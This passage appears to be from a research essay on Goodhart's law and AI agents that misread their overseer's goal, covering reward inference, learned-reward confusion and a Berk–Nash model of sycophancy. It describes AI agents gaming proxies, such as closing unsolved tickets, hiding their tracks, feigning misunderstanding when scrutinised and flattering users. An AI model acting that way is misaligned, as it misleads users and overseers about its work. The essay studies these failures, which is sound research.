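*Coordination failure* occurs when agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible. Manheim says that coordination is especially hard when agents don't fully know or understand each other's goals, which is the nearest his paper comes to a mistaken agent. But his models of this mode are about wasteful bidding. Agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, and whatever they spend on bidding they can't spend on using it. If two agents have 10 units of money each and both bid 1, each gets half the resource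 and has 9 left to use it with. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. In one version, the agents overspend even though they all have identical goals, nobody has misread anybody's goal, and no measure has lost its meaning.

Game theory usually assumes that players have common knowledge of each other's objectives. In a companion post, *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim says he thinks this is impossible in practice, partly because an agent's model of the world has to be smaller than the world and may not have room for another agent's complete preferences. An agent could instead assign probabilities to several possible goals, but those probabilities would need to be right, and the true goal might not be among the options. He says that dropping the assumption of common knowledge makes the failures in his paper possible, and that accidental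 steering and coordination failure can affect even cooperating agents.

This makes misread goals a background condition for multi-agent failure. In the models, each agent has a goal and a metric, but no variable represents what it thinks another agent's goal is.

### A wrong belief about the causal diagram

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, from the research group Convergence Analysis, starts from beliefs instead of actions. Mateusz, who credits the ideas to a colleague named Justin, claims that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding how three variables are causally related: the intervention I, the target T that the agent wants to improve, and the measure M through which the agent observes T. In the basic case, I affects T and T affects M.

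An agent can be wrong about such a diagram in three respects.

*Structure* means which variables exist and which arrows connect them. Medical researchers long suspected that amyloid plaques help cause Alzheimer's disease and tried to develop drugs against the plaques. If the plaques are only a symptom, removing them won't necessarily help.

*Function* is how strongly, and in what way, one variable affects another. Doctors used to advise keeping small children away from allergens, but this turned out to make allergies more likely.

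*Randomness* is the distribution of whatever the diagram leaves to chance. A planner who assumes severe accidents are rarer than they are will prepare badly for them.

The typology also classifies errors by when they arose. In a *learning failure*, the agent's diagram was wrong from the start. In a *transfer failure*, it was right when the agent learned it, but the world changed before the agent acted. In a *non-interference failure*, it was right until the agent's own intervention made it wrong. Combining these with the three respects gives nine types. Mateusz classifies Garrabrant's causal failures as errors about structure, extremal failure as a special case of an error about function, and adversarial failure as a special case of the world having changed since the agent learned about it.

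This account seems to contradict Manheim and Garrabrant, who say that causal failure doesn't require an incorrect understanding. Manheim doesn't seem entirely settled on this, since he calls causal failure "always a mistake of understanding" in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*. Much of the disagreement comes from the definitions. Manheim and Garrabrant define failure as a collapse in the statistical relation between proxy and goal. Mateusz defines it as an agent getting less of its target than it expected and, on learning this, seeing that it should have acted differently. If Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill builder expects the wind to slow but builds the windmills anyway because they are worth it, the statistical relation still collapses, but nothing has failed by Mateusz's definition.

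The support-desk agent is hard to place in the typology because the answer depends on whose diagram we use. In the agent's diagram, the intervention is closing tickets and the target is a short queue. Closing tickets does shorten the queue as the agent expects, so its diagram is correct in every respect and none of the nine types applies. The typology takes the preferences over T as given and covers mistakes about how to satisfy them, but the support-desk agent is mistaken about which preferences to satisfy.

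The manager's diagram did fail, because its arrow from "problem solved" to "ticket closed" was accurate only while people closed the tickets, and the manager chose to bring in the agent. That is a structural error of the non-interference type. If the manager had done nothing and a software vendor had quietly changed the agent's behaviour, it would be a transfer failure instead. Mateusz points out that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by setting its variables, so when an intervention seems to break one, the diagram must have left something out. The manager's diagram left out who closes the tickets and why.

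We can fit the agent's own error into the typology by treating the manager's wishes as one more fact about the world. Let T be "the manager gets what he wants". The agent believes that a short queue causes T. In fact, solving problems causes both, and the agent has mistaken a correlation for a cause. This is a structural learning failure, much like the plaques case.

I think this translation is legitimate, but it leaves out a difference in how the agent could discover its error. Researchers can clear the plaques and check whether patients improve, and they mostly agree about what counts as improvement. The support-desk agent can shorten the queue and check that it is short, but it can't tell from the queue whether the manager wanted that. It would have to ask him or learn from his reactions.

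### Does it deserve its own category?

The case against a separate category is that the existing ones already describe the damage. If 70 unsolved tickets are marked closed, the relation between M and G is the same whether the agent was confused, greedy or following a formula. Manheim takes roughly this view in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, where he says that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, what happened at the support desk was a causal failure, and the agent's mistake only explains how it came about.

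The post he was replying to also gives a reason to be wary of adding categories. According to the post, regressional and extremal failures have statistical definitions, while adversarial failure is defined by who is involved and is too broad to be very useful. By the end, its author decides to keep the adversarial category but wants to subdivide it. The suggested subdivisions concern a principal who delegates work to an agent and gets the incentives wrong. For instance, one robot was learning to navigate a room in which most of the available reward was negative. Leaving the room ended the episode without a penalty, so the robot learned to leave as fast as possible. Another subdivision covers agents that corrupt the information they report. The list doesn't include agents that misread what the principal wants.

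In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), Krakovna and Kumar also have trouble placing "adversarial" failure alongside the other three kinds. They match those three to different stages of building a system at which the designer's wishes can get lost. Adversarial failure has no stage of its own, because an adversary can exploit an error made at any of them.

Kai Fronsdal's *A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) distinguishes mechanisms from effects. *Mechanisms* are ways a proxy can diverge from the goal, including tampering, in which the agent changes the causal structure that connects them. *Effects* are the two ways an agent can set off a mechanism. A "naive" agent honestly tries to raise the proxy, while an "adversarial" agent exploits the proxy for some other goal V.

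A mistaken agent may fit neither the honest nor the adversarial kind of proxy failure, or it may fit both. It is honest, but it may not be trying to raise the proxy. It can also satisfy Fronsdal's formal condition for an adversary, which is that pursuing the agent's goal, V, has a negative value for the true goal. He measures how well two goals agree by the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The cosine is 1 when the same change improves both goals fastest, and negative when the change that improves one fastest makes the other worse. The support-desk agent's pursuit of a short queue cut the number of solved problems from 80 to 30, so the agent meets the condition even though it meant well. Fronsdal's description in words adds that an adversary acts deliberately, but the inequality doesn't include that requirement. He says it is an open question whether anyone can clearly distinguish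 honest from adversarial effects.

The best argument for treating mistaken agents as a separate kind of proxy failure is that they need a different remedy. Garrabrant suggests a remedy for each of his four kinds. For noise, he suggests choosing proxies that correlate more tightly with the goal, and still picking the option with the highest score. For extremes, he suggests stopping at a score that is high but still within the range of familiar cases. For causal failure, he suggests checking that the proxy actually causes the goal before acting on it. For adversaries, he suggests keeping the proxy secret, although he doubts that this would work on a superintelligent adversary.

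None of these addresses an agent's mistaken belief about the goal, and secrecy could easily make the mistake worse. The desk's measure counts reopened tickets against the team, so an agent that knew this might have guessed that unsolved problems mattered. If the manager hides the measure to prevent gaming, the agent loses one of the better clues to what he wants.

Better knowledge of causes isn't enough either. In the comments on *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim imagines a person who asks an AI for a glass of water. The AI knows that water comes in an ordinary and a heavy form, and decides the glass should contain equal amounts of each. The person may never have heard of heavy water, and Manheim supposes that the harm would take months to show, so a human checking the AI's work might not catch it. He offers this as an example of trouble with causal connections, but he also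 says that the AI may have a better causal model than the human does. The AI doesn't know what people mean by a glass of water.

A mistaken belief is a reason why an agent acts, so it doesn't look like a fifth kind of proxy failure. The same belief can lead to a causal failure at a support desk or an extremal one somewhere else. In Fronsdal's division into mechanisms and effects, it fits naturally beside the naive and adversarial agents. The objection that the damage looks the same is correct, but it matters mainly for describing the damage, because stopping it requires knowing what kind of agent is causing it.

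### What would each agent do?

Several of these cases are commonly called specification gaming. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their examples include King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for, and a student who copies homework to get a good mark. The definition is about behaviour, so it covers a literal optimiser as well as a gaming agent. A mistaken agent might not even satisfy the literal specification, as when the desk's score falls to 44%.

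Suppose the manager at the support desk can explain that he wants customers' problems solved, hide the score, or raise the penalty for closing an unsolved ticket, which he enforces through occasional audits. The table gives the three agents' likely responses, inferred from their definitions rather than observed in an experiment.

| Agent | Told the true goal | Measure hidden | Heavier penalties |
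| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Literal optimiser | No change unless someone rewrites its objective | Gets stuck, or repeats whatever used to raise M | Changes only if the penalty is part of its objective |
| Gaming agent | No change, since it already knew | Finds gaming harder, and may look for the measure | Stops if the penalty outweighs the gain; otherwise may hide its tracks |
| Mistaken agent | Changes course if it understands the explanation | No change if it wasn't aiming at M | Learns that something is wrong, but not necessarily what |

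The difference between gaming and mistaken belief is clearest in how agents respond to penalties. Suppose a contractor gets $2 for each closed ticket and the manager audits one ticket in 50. A false closure pays off on average if the penalty is under $100, so raising it from $50 to $150 could stop the gaming. For a mistaken agent, the size of the penalty matters much less than what the agent can learn from it. An agent that has just lost $50 may conclude that it closed the ticket too slowly, or that its closing note was rude. Losing $150 would give it more reason to look for its mistake, but no more information about what the mistake was.

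Hiding the measure has a less predictable effect on mistaken agents. It has no effect on an agent that was trying to shorten the queue, but it may well help one that took M to be the goal, because merely seeing a measure seems to be enough to make some managers confuse it with what it stands for.

Explaining the goal is not a reliable test of whether an agent is mistaken or gaming the measure. A mistaken agent should stop making false closures once the manager explains what he wants. But a gaming agent that expects closer scrutiny after the conversation also has good reason to stop for a while and pretend it had misunderstood.

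## How does an agent arrive at a wrong view of the goal?

An agent can observe accurately, reason correctly and still be wrong about what its overseer wants. Because this mistake is easy to make honestly, an agent that games a proxy measure can plausibly pretend it misunderstood.

Reward inference, which estimates someone's goal from their behaviour, usually goes as follows.

1. The agent starts with a set of hypotheses about the goal and a probability for each. A hypothesis is a reward function r, which gives every outcome a score.
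2. For each hypothesis, the agent predicts how an overseer with that goal would behave.
3. When the overseer does something, the agent applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance that hypothesis gave to what the overseer did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The second step needs a model of human choice. The usual one assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip, mostly when the options are close. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that someone picks option c as

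P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have picked. The number β describes how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 they choose at random. If one of two options is better by one unit, they pick it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Bayes' rule then gives

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r).

Jeon and colleagues argue that many kinds of behaviour fit this formula once the agent works out what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should conclude that it was about to do something worse than doing nothing. Similarly, a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence that somebody prefers them that way. But the agent has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and it may guess wrong.

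### Twenty closed tickets

To see how slowly this can work, suppose the support-desk agent spends its first weeks watching the staff. It considers two hypotheses about whether the manager values solved problems or just closed tickets, solved or not. The staff solve 95% of the tickets they close (slightly more than in the earlier example), but the agent can't see which ones. During these weeks the manager phones customers after each closure, so he has a good idea of which problems are solved. The agent hears only whether he praises the closure.

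| Closures | Chance of praise if he values solutions | Chance of praise if he values closure alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solved (95%) | 90% | 90% |
| Unsolved (5%) | 10% | 90% |
| All | 86% | 90% |

In fact he values solutions, so 20 closures bring an average of 17.2 praises and 2.8 silences. Each praise raises the odds on the wrong hypothesis slightly, multiplying them by 0.90/0.86, and each silence multiplies them by 0.10/0.14. Over 20 typical closures, those odds fall by only 15%. An agent that began with 50% belief in the wrong hypothesis ends at about 46%. One that began at 60%, perhaps because of the large queue counter on the dashboard, ends at about 56%, and will start closing unsolved tickets if it acts on the likelier hypothesis.

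Luck also matters a lot. An agent that began with 50% credence in the wrong hypothesis will favour it if it hears praise 18 or more times, which happens in 45% of runs. The agent that began at 60% needs about 51 typical closures before its credence drops below half.

The evidence is weak because both hypotheses predict the same praise for solved tickets. The agent could distinguish them only from tickets that were closed without being solved, and it doesn't know which those are. The better the staff do their job, the fewer of these tickets there are, so the less an observer can learn about the goal behind their work. If the agent could identify them, seeing the manager withhold praise for just one would lower the probability of the wrong hypothesis from 60% to 14%.

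This agent's hypotheses included the true goal, and its model of its manager was correct, so watching the manager longer would eventually have corrected its mistake, at least until its own actions began to affect the evidence. Some other errors don't go away with more data.

### A wrong model of how people choose

Suppose the manager praises 95% of solved closures, not 90% as the agent assumes. He then praises about 91% of all closures. The wrong hypothesis predicts 90% and the right one predicts 86%, so an agent that initially gave each a 50% chance will be over 99% sure of the wrong one after 500 typical closures. The two predictions are so similar that a small error about how often the manager praises solved closures outweighs the difference between them.

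*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that in tasks with continuous actions, an agent can infer a badly wrong reward even when a person behaves almost exactly as its model predicts. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half of the largest squared error possible. However, in the proof, the person's behaviour differs from the model's predictions at precisely the actions the agent happened to observe, which Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider unlikely in practice.

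Their encouraging result is that the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model of it, so a better model gives a tighter bound. This assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to goals (technically, strong log-concavity). Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate has made someone less likely to pick vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to pick vanilla. They also found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

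Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who believed they had more control over their movements than they did. They also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from the way people flew. The players handled gravity badly and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that modelled them as experts would misjudge where they were heading. As the researchers moved the learner's model closer to the players' real behaviour, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily. They saw no sign that a small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred reward.

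A person's irrationality seems to matter less than whether the agent knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know how a simulated person is irrational with learners that always assume noisy rationality. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between types of irrationality. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see far enough ahead to notice a better, more distant one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

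*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) is more pessimistic. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from a person's actions in a task with many steps. The paper examines when a learner with a wrong model of the person is still guaranteed to find a reward with the same best policies as the true one. If the learner assumes the person behaves perfectly, any error in that model breaks the guarantee. Assuming noisy rationality is safer, because the learner still gets the best policies right as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. But under all the standard models, the guarantee fails if the learner is wrong about what the person's actions lead to or about their discount rate, which is how much they value later rewards compared with earlier ones.

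An agent can mistake the manager's goal if it assumes the wrong discount rate. Suppose the manager spends a morning writing a help page instead of answering tickets because he expects the page to save work for months. An agent that underestimates his patience may conclude that he enjoys writing help pages.

Skalse and Abate expected in their 2022 paper that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they show that this isn't guaranteed. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically. Any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, which makes the two nearly unrelated. They also prove that a model of behaviour tolerates small errors exactly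 when very different goals always produce noticeably different behaviour. The noisily rational model doesn't have this property over the full range of possible goals, and the support-desk example fails for a similar reason.

The two groups' results conflict less than they seem to. Skalse and Abate object that their predecessors assumed only one reward fits the data best, and that they measured reward error by the distance between parameters. Two rewards can be close by that measure and still rank policies in opposite orders. These criticisms are fair, but Skalse and Abate's own results concern the worst case over a very wide range of rewards, and they acknowledge that restricting the range could remove some of the bad cases. The learners in the Lunar Lander experiments, by contrast, had to find a single number. An agent can probably manage with a rough model of people if it already knows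 what sort of thing its overseer wants and the remaining hypotheses predict clearly different behaviour, but it can't count on a rough model being enough if it has to work out the whole goal.

### Features that go along with the goal

Even with a good model of choice, an agent may mistake something that merely accompanies the goal for the goal itself. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a patient and scratching an itch. They used a known true reward to generate preferences between pairs of attempts, trained a neural network on 52,326 such pairs to predict the preferences, and then trained a robot to maximise the network's predicted reward. For comparison, they trained another robot on the true reward.

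| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward also preferred the failing robots to the successful ones, so the robots were doing what it asked of them.

In the feeding task, nearly all the training attempts brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front. The network therefore learned to reward a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a small distance between them. Both values fall until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the distance grows but the difference keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and even behind the patient's head.

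High accuracy on unseen pairs did not reveal the mistake because those pairs came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. In a later experiment with noisy preferences, a network with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse robot than one with 98.5%. The mistake appears only when a robot acts on the learned reward and reaches situations that were rare or absent in the data.

The problem gets much worse when the reward network can't observe what the goal depends on. When the network couldn't observe the food on the spoon, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view, trained on the true reward, succeeded 99% of the time. Since the robot could do the task without seeing the food, the failure came from the reward network, which couldn't learn what the task was. The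 support-desk agent is in much the same position as the network, because it can't see whether a ticket is solved.

The networks were small, and the preferences came from a formula instead of real people, so the success rates don't apply to modern systems.

### Means mistaken for ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. If she likes how vegetables taste, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it would do better to look for healthier ice cream.

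This confusion can be harmful even when it leads an agent to take the steps towards a goal, as the paper's main example shows. An agent moves between three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1, and the goal, which is worth a large amount M. It can stay at the intermediate step as long as it likes. Reaching the goal sends it back to the ordinary state, where each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε.

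Let M be 100 and ε be 1%. Going for the goal takes about 102 steps per round and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent thinks the intermediate step is worth +5. It then calculates that going for the goal earns 105 per round, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the intermediate step earns 5 per step, so it stays there forever. The overseer gets −1 per step, the worst average possible in this environment.

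Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state world. Suppose the learned reward mixes a state's true reward with its value, meaning the future reward someone can expect from being there. The agent gets stuck at the intermediate step if M is large enough and ε small enough, however little weight the value has.

Ordinary reward learning can produce such a mixture. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they prefer the one with more reward. But people also consider where each clip ends up. If the clips are single steps from the same starting point and there is enough data, the method learns only the value and ignores the immediate reward. Longer clips give a mixture of the two. This is a special case of a wrong model of choice, since the learner doesn't account for people looking ahead.

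They argue that the error is dangerous when the agent can't reach the rewarding states often and can easily repeat a useful but unrewarding step. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder to get a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

A support desk meets both conditions. The manager praises staff who ask customers good follow-up questions, because the answers help solve the problem. An agent that believes he wants the questions themselves can keep asking them indefinitely, even though it can solve each problem only once.

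The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. The form of the confusion also matters. If people's ratings reflect how much worse an action is than the best one available, treating those ratings as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged in theory. But Marklund and colleagues note that agents did poorly in earlier experiments where the learned ratings were only approximate.

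### When no hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses the agent considers. If they are all wrong, one of them will usually still end up more probable than the others.

Suppose the support-desk manager mainly wants to keep his large customers happy. He praises 90% of closures for large customers and 10% of the others. Half of the tickets come from large customers, so in a typical run of 20 closures he praises 10. An agent that considers only the two original hypotheses, and starts out thinking them equally likely, will then be 95% sure that he values solutions in general. If he did, he would praise so few closures only about once in 7,000 runs, but the agent is confident because the other hypothesis fits the evidence even worse.

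*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot with this problem. A person pushes the robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses about what people might care about includes distance from the table. The robot then treats the push as evidence for whichever hypothesis fits best.

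In this method, the robot estimates both the goal and β, the reliability of the person's choices. If the person looks unreliable under every hypothesis, the robot should suspect its list of hypotheses instead of the person. For the support-desk agent, getting praise half the time would suggest a β near zero under both hypotheses, as if the manager were tossing a coin.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. They describe the results as promising but limited to movement tasks with few possible goals. A longer list of hypotheses makes it harder for an agent to detect that the overseer's actual goal is missing from the list, because some hypothesis will fit almost any single correction, perhaps with a little noise. The agent may need many varied corrections before it notices that no one hypothesis fits them all.

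### What a wrong belief costs

A wrong belief does no harm until the agent acts on it, and the harm isn't proportional to the error. A simple model of shopping shows this. An agent spends a household's budget on several goods. The household's utility is Σ c_j log x_j, where x_j is the amount of good j and c_j is how much the household values it. The best plan is to spend on each good in proportion to its value. But the agent only has estimates ĉ_j, so it spends in proportion to those. If C is the sum of the true values and Ĉ the sum of the estimates, the household loses

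L = Σ c_j log [(c_j / C) / (ĉ_j / Ĉ)].

This is C times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated shares. For a household that values two goods equally, the table gives the budget cut that would hurt as much as the agent's mistake.

| Agent's split between the two goods | Equivalent budget cut |
| --- | --- |
| 50 / 50 | None |
| 60 / 40 | 2% |
| 90 / 10 | 40% |
| 99 / 1 | 80% |
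| 100 / 0 | The whole budget |

Small errors reduce utility only slightly here, but forgetting something the household needs is disastrous. This is largely because utility is logarithmic, so it falls without limit as the amount of any good approaches zero. If the household could do without a good, forgetting it would cause only a finite loss.

In a simulation of the same model, an agent ranked 1,000 plans using wrong estimates. When its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 3, the plan it ranked highest was still the best choice on average. When they were off by a factor of about 20, plans got better up to about the 95th percentile of the agent's ranking, then sharply worse, so the agent would have done better by choosing a plan at that percentile than the one it ranked highest.

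The model represents the loss from a mistaken belief, but not proxy corruption, because the household isn't relying on any measure.

### Beliefs and trained-in objectives

An agent can pursue the wrong goal without having any belief about what its overseer wants. In CoinRun, a video game that researchers use to test learning agents, the player has to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the finding that agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Running to the right achieved both goals during training, so the agent may keep doing it when the coin is somewhere else.

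Tien and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from the failure of their feeding robot. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns the wrong objective even though the true reward is available throughout training. The feeding robot's reward was wrong because the network had inferred it incorrectly from the preferences. The robot maximised this fixed estimate, which a separate learning process had already made, and held no belief about the patient.

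A mistake about the goal can be in an agent's current beliefs, in a learned reward or in habits formed during training. Only an agent whose beliefs are wrong is strictly mistaken. Correcting a learned reward means collecting better preferences and retraining. The CoinRun agent would need to train on levels with the coin in other places, since it can't understand an explanation.

A language-model agent at the support desk might close unsolved tickets because it misunderstands the manager's goal or because training gave it a habit of closing tickets quickly. The behavior would look the same in both cases. Explaining the goal should correct the misunderstanding, but an agent with the habit might describe the goal perfectly and still close tickets too soon.

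## Can a mistaken belief confirm itself?

The support-desk agent had no influence on what it saw while it was only watching the staff close tickets. Once an agent starts acting, it partly chooses its evidence, because it learns most about the things it does. A wrong belief can then lead to behaviour that produces more evidence for that belief.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes a decision maker who can consider only certain models of the world, which may all be wrong. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does whatever looks best according to them. Her behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal given some belief, and that belief fits the data her behaviour produces at least as well as any other she can hold.

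The first half of the name comes from Berk, who showed in 1966 that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false ends up believing the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin. Someone who thinks the chance of heads must be 25%, 30%, 60% or 90% will become certain that it is 60%. Someone who allows only 25% and 75% will keep swinging between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other, because the two fit equally well.

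When the data depend on what the decision maker does, so does the best fit. Let σ(a) be the share of the time she takes action a, and K(θ, a) the divergence between the true results of a and the results that hypothesis θ predicts. The best-fitting hypotheses are those that minimise

Σ σ(a) · K(θ, a).

The behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief for which

1. only best-fitting hypotheses have positive probability, and
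2. every action she ever takes has the highest expected payoff, given that belief.

Nash equilibrium replaces the first condition with the requirement that her belief be correct. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An action she never takes has σ(a) = 0 and drops out of the sum, so only her list of hypotheses limits her beliefs about it.

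One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, and her comments have no effect. But she doesn't allow for regression to the mean, so she attributes any change to her comment. If she criticises below-average performances and praises above-average ones, the criticised students improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average and the praised ones get worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism works and praise backfires, and starts criticising some good performances too.

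The instructor tries both actions all the time and still doesn't discover her error. A diner who never goes to the restaurant across the road because he thinks it is bad is in a different situation, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. One visit could end it. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), a self-confirming belief has to match the results of every action the person takes, whereas a Berk–Nash belief only has to fit those results as well as the person's hypotheses allow.

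### A model of sycophancy

AI systems often agree with users who are wrong, a behavior called sycophancy. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models it as a Berk–Nash equilibrium. In the model, an agent answers users who hold false beliefs, and can either agree with them or honestly correct them. Users approve a share p_S of the agreeing replies and a share p_H of the honest ones. The agent tries to maximize approval but doesn't know these rates.

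The agent also can't represent approval for agreement and approval for honesty separately. Each of its hypotheses is a single number θ, the chance of approval if it agrees, and it takes the chance of approval if it is honest to be 1 − θ. So it assumes that users who like agreement dislike correction to the same degree.

This makes the best fit easy to work out. According to hypothesis θ, users approve an agreeing reply with probability θ, and they also disapprove of an honest one with probability θ. Each of those two events therefore counts as one vote for agreement, and the opposite two events count as votes for honesty. The best-fitting θ is the share of votes for agreement. If s is how often the agent agrees, this is

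θ* = s · p_S + (1 − s) · (1 − p_H).

The agent agrees if θ* is above 0.5 and is honest if it is below.

If users approve 60% of agreeing replies and 80% of honest ones, even an agent that only wants approval does better by being honest.

| How often the agent agrees | Approval it expects for agreeing | Approval it expects for honesty | What it does next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 0.60 | 0.40 | Agrees |
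| 90% | 0.56 | 0.44 | Agrees |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Is honest |
| Never | 0.20 | 0.80 | Is honest |

An agent that always agrees correctly expects agreement to earn 0.6. It also expects honesty to earn 0.4, and because it is never honest, it observes nothing that contradicts this belief and never learns that honesty would earn 0.8. An agent that is always honest never tests agreement and is just as wrong about it, but that mistake is harmless because honesty earns more.

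Which of the two happens depends partly on luck. Suppose the agent starts with no votes either way, always does what looks better, and tosses a coin when the votes are tied. With these approval rates, it ends up agreeing forever in about 23% of runs.

### Four regions

Leaving aside cases where a rate is exactly 0.5, Xu and colleagues divide the possible approval rates into four regions.

| Approval rates | Agent that assumes a trade-off | Agent that knows both rates |
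| --- | --- | --- |
| p_S above 0.5, p_H below | Ends up agreeing | Agrees |
| p_H above 0.5, p_S below | Ends up honest | Is honest |
| Both above 0.5 | Can get stuck with either | Does whichever earns more |
| Both below 0.5 | Keeps switching | Does whichever earns more |

For honesty to be the only behaviour that can persist, p_H must be above 0.5 and p_S below it. An agent that knew both rates would be honest whenever p_H was higher than p_S. If every pair of rates were equally likely, the first condition would hold 25% of the time and the second 50% of the time.

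For the last region, where behaviour never settles, Xu and colleagues use Berk–Nash rationalizability, which Esponda and Pouzo developed in later work. The procedure starts with every possible action and removes any that isn't optimal under any belief the agent could form from some mixture of the remaining actions. This repeats until no more actions can be removed. Any action the agent keeps returning to in the long run must be among those left. When both rates are below 0.5, both actions remain. An agent that agrees gets little approval and infers that honesty must do well. It then tries honesty, gets little approval for that too, and goes back to agreeing.

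Xu and colleagues say that this region has no Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they mean only equilibria in which the agent always takes the same action. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, although the agent may have to mix actions. With approval rates of 0.2 for agreeing and 0.4 for honesty, the agent agrees a quarter of the time in equilibrium. An agent with a complete memory would keep switching, but its overall rate of agreement would approach 25%. Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example of a monopolist with a wrong model of demand who can charge either 2 or 10. In equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36.

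The same algebra applies to other pairs of actions. Xu and colleagues use it for hallucination by replacing agreement with a fluent but false answer and honesty with a true but less polished one.

### How much depends on the trade-off?

The agent keeps agreeing mainly because it assumes that the two approval rates add up to 1. Since it always agrees, it has no evidence about honesty, so it estimates honesty's approval rate by subtracting agreement's rate of 0.6 from 1, which gives 0.4. If it assumed a total of 1.4, it would correctly expect honesty to earn 0.8 and would switch at once. The critical value of 0.5 also depends on this assumption, because it is half the assumed total. It is therefore little help in predicting how often real users would have to disapprove of flattery before an AI system stopped flattering them.

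The restriction is implausible if taken literally, because a modern language model can easily describe a user who appreciates both support and correction. It is more believable that the model has a strong habit of expecting a trade-off between them. But an agent that merely finds other possibilities unlikely will eventually change its mind if it keeps getting evidence for them. A purely Bayesian agent, however, can never come to believe in a process outside its model, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note in *Which misspecifications persist*.

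Comparing the restricted agent with one that knows both rates also makes the restriction look more harmful than it is. A more natural comparison is with an agent that can represent the two rates separately but has to learn them, and this agent can get stuck too. If it knows that agreement earns 0.6 and guesses that honesty earns 0.5, it will keep agreeing, just as the diner keeps avoiding the restaurant. It can even get stuck where the restricted agent can't. If agreement earns 0.4 and honesty 0.6, the restricted agent infers from its poor results that honesty must earn 0.6, and switches. An agent with separate estimates that wrongly expects honesty to earn 0.3 has no reason to try it.

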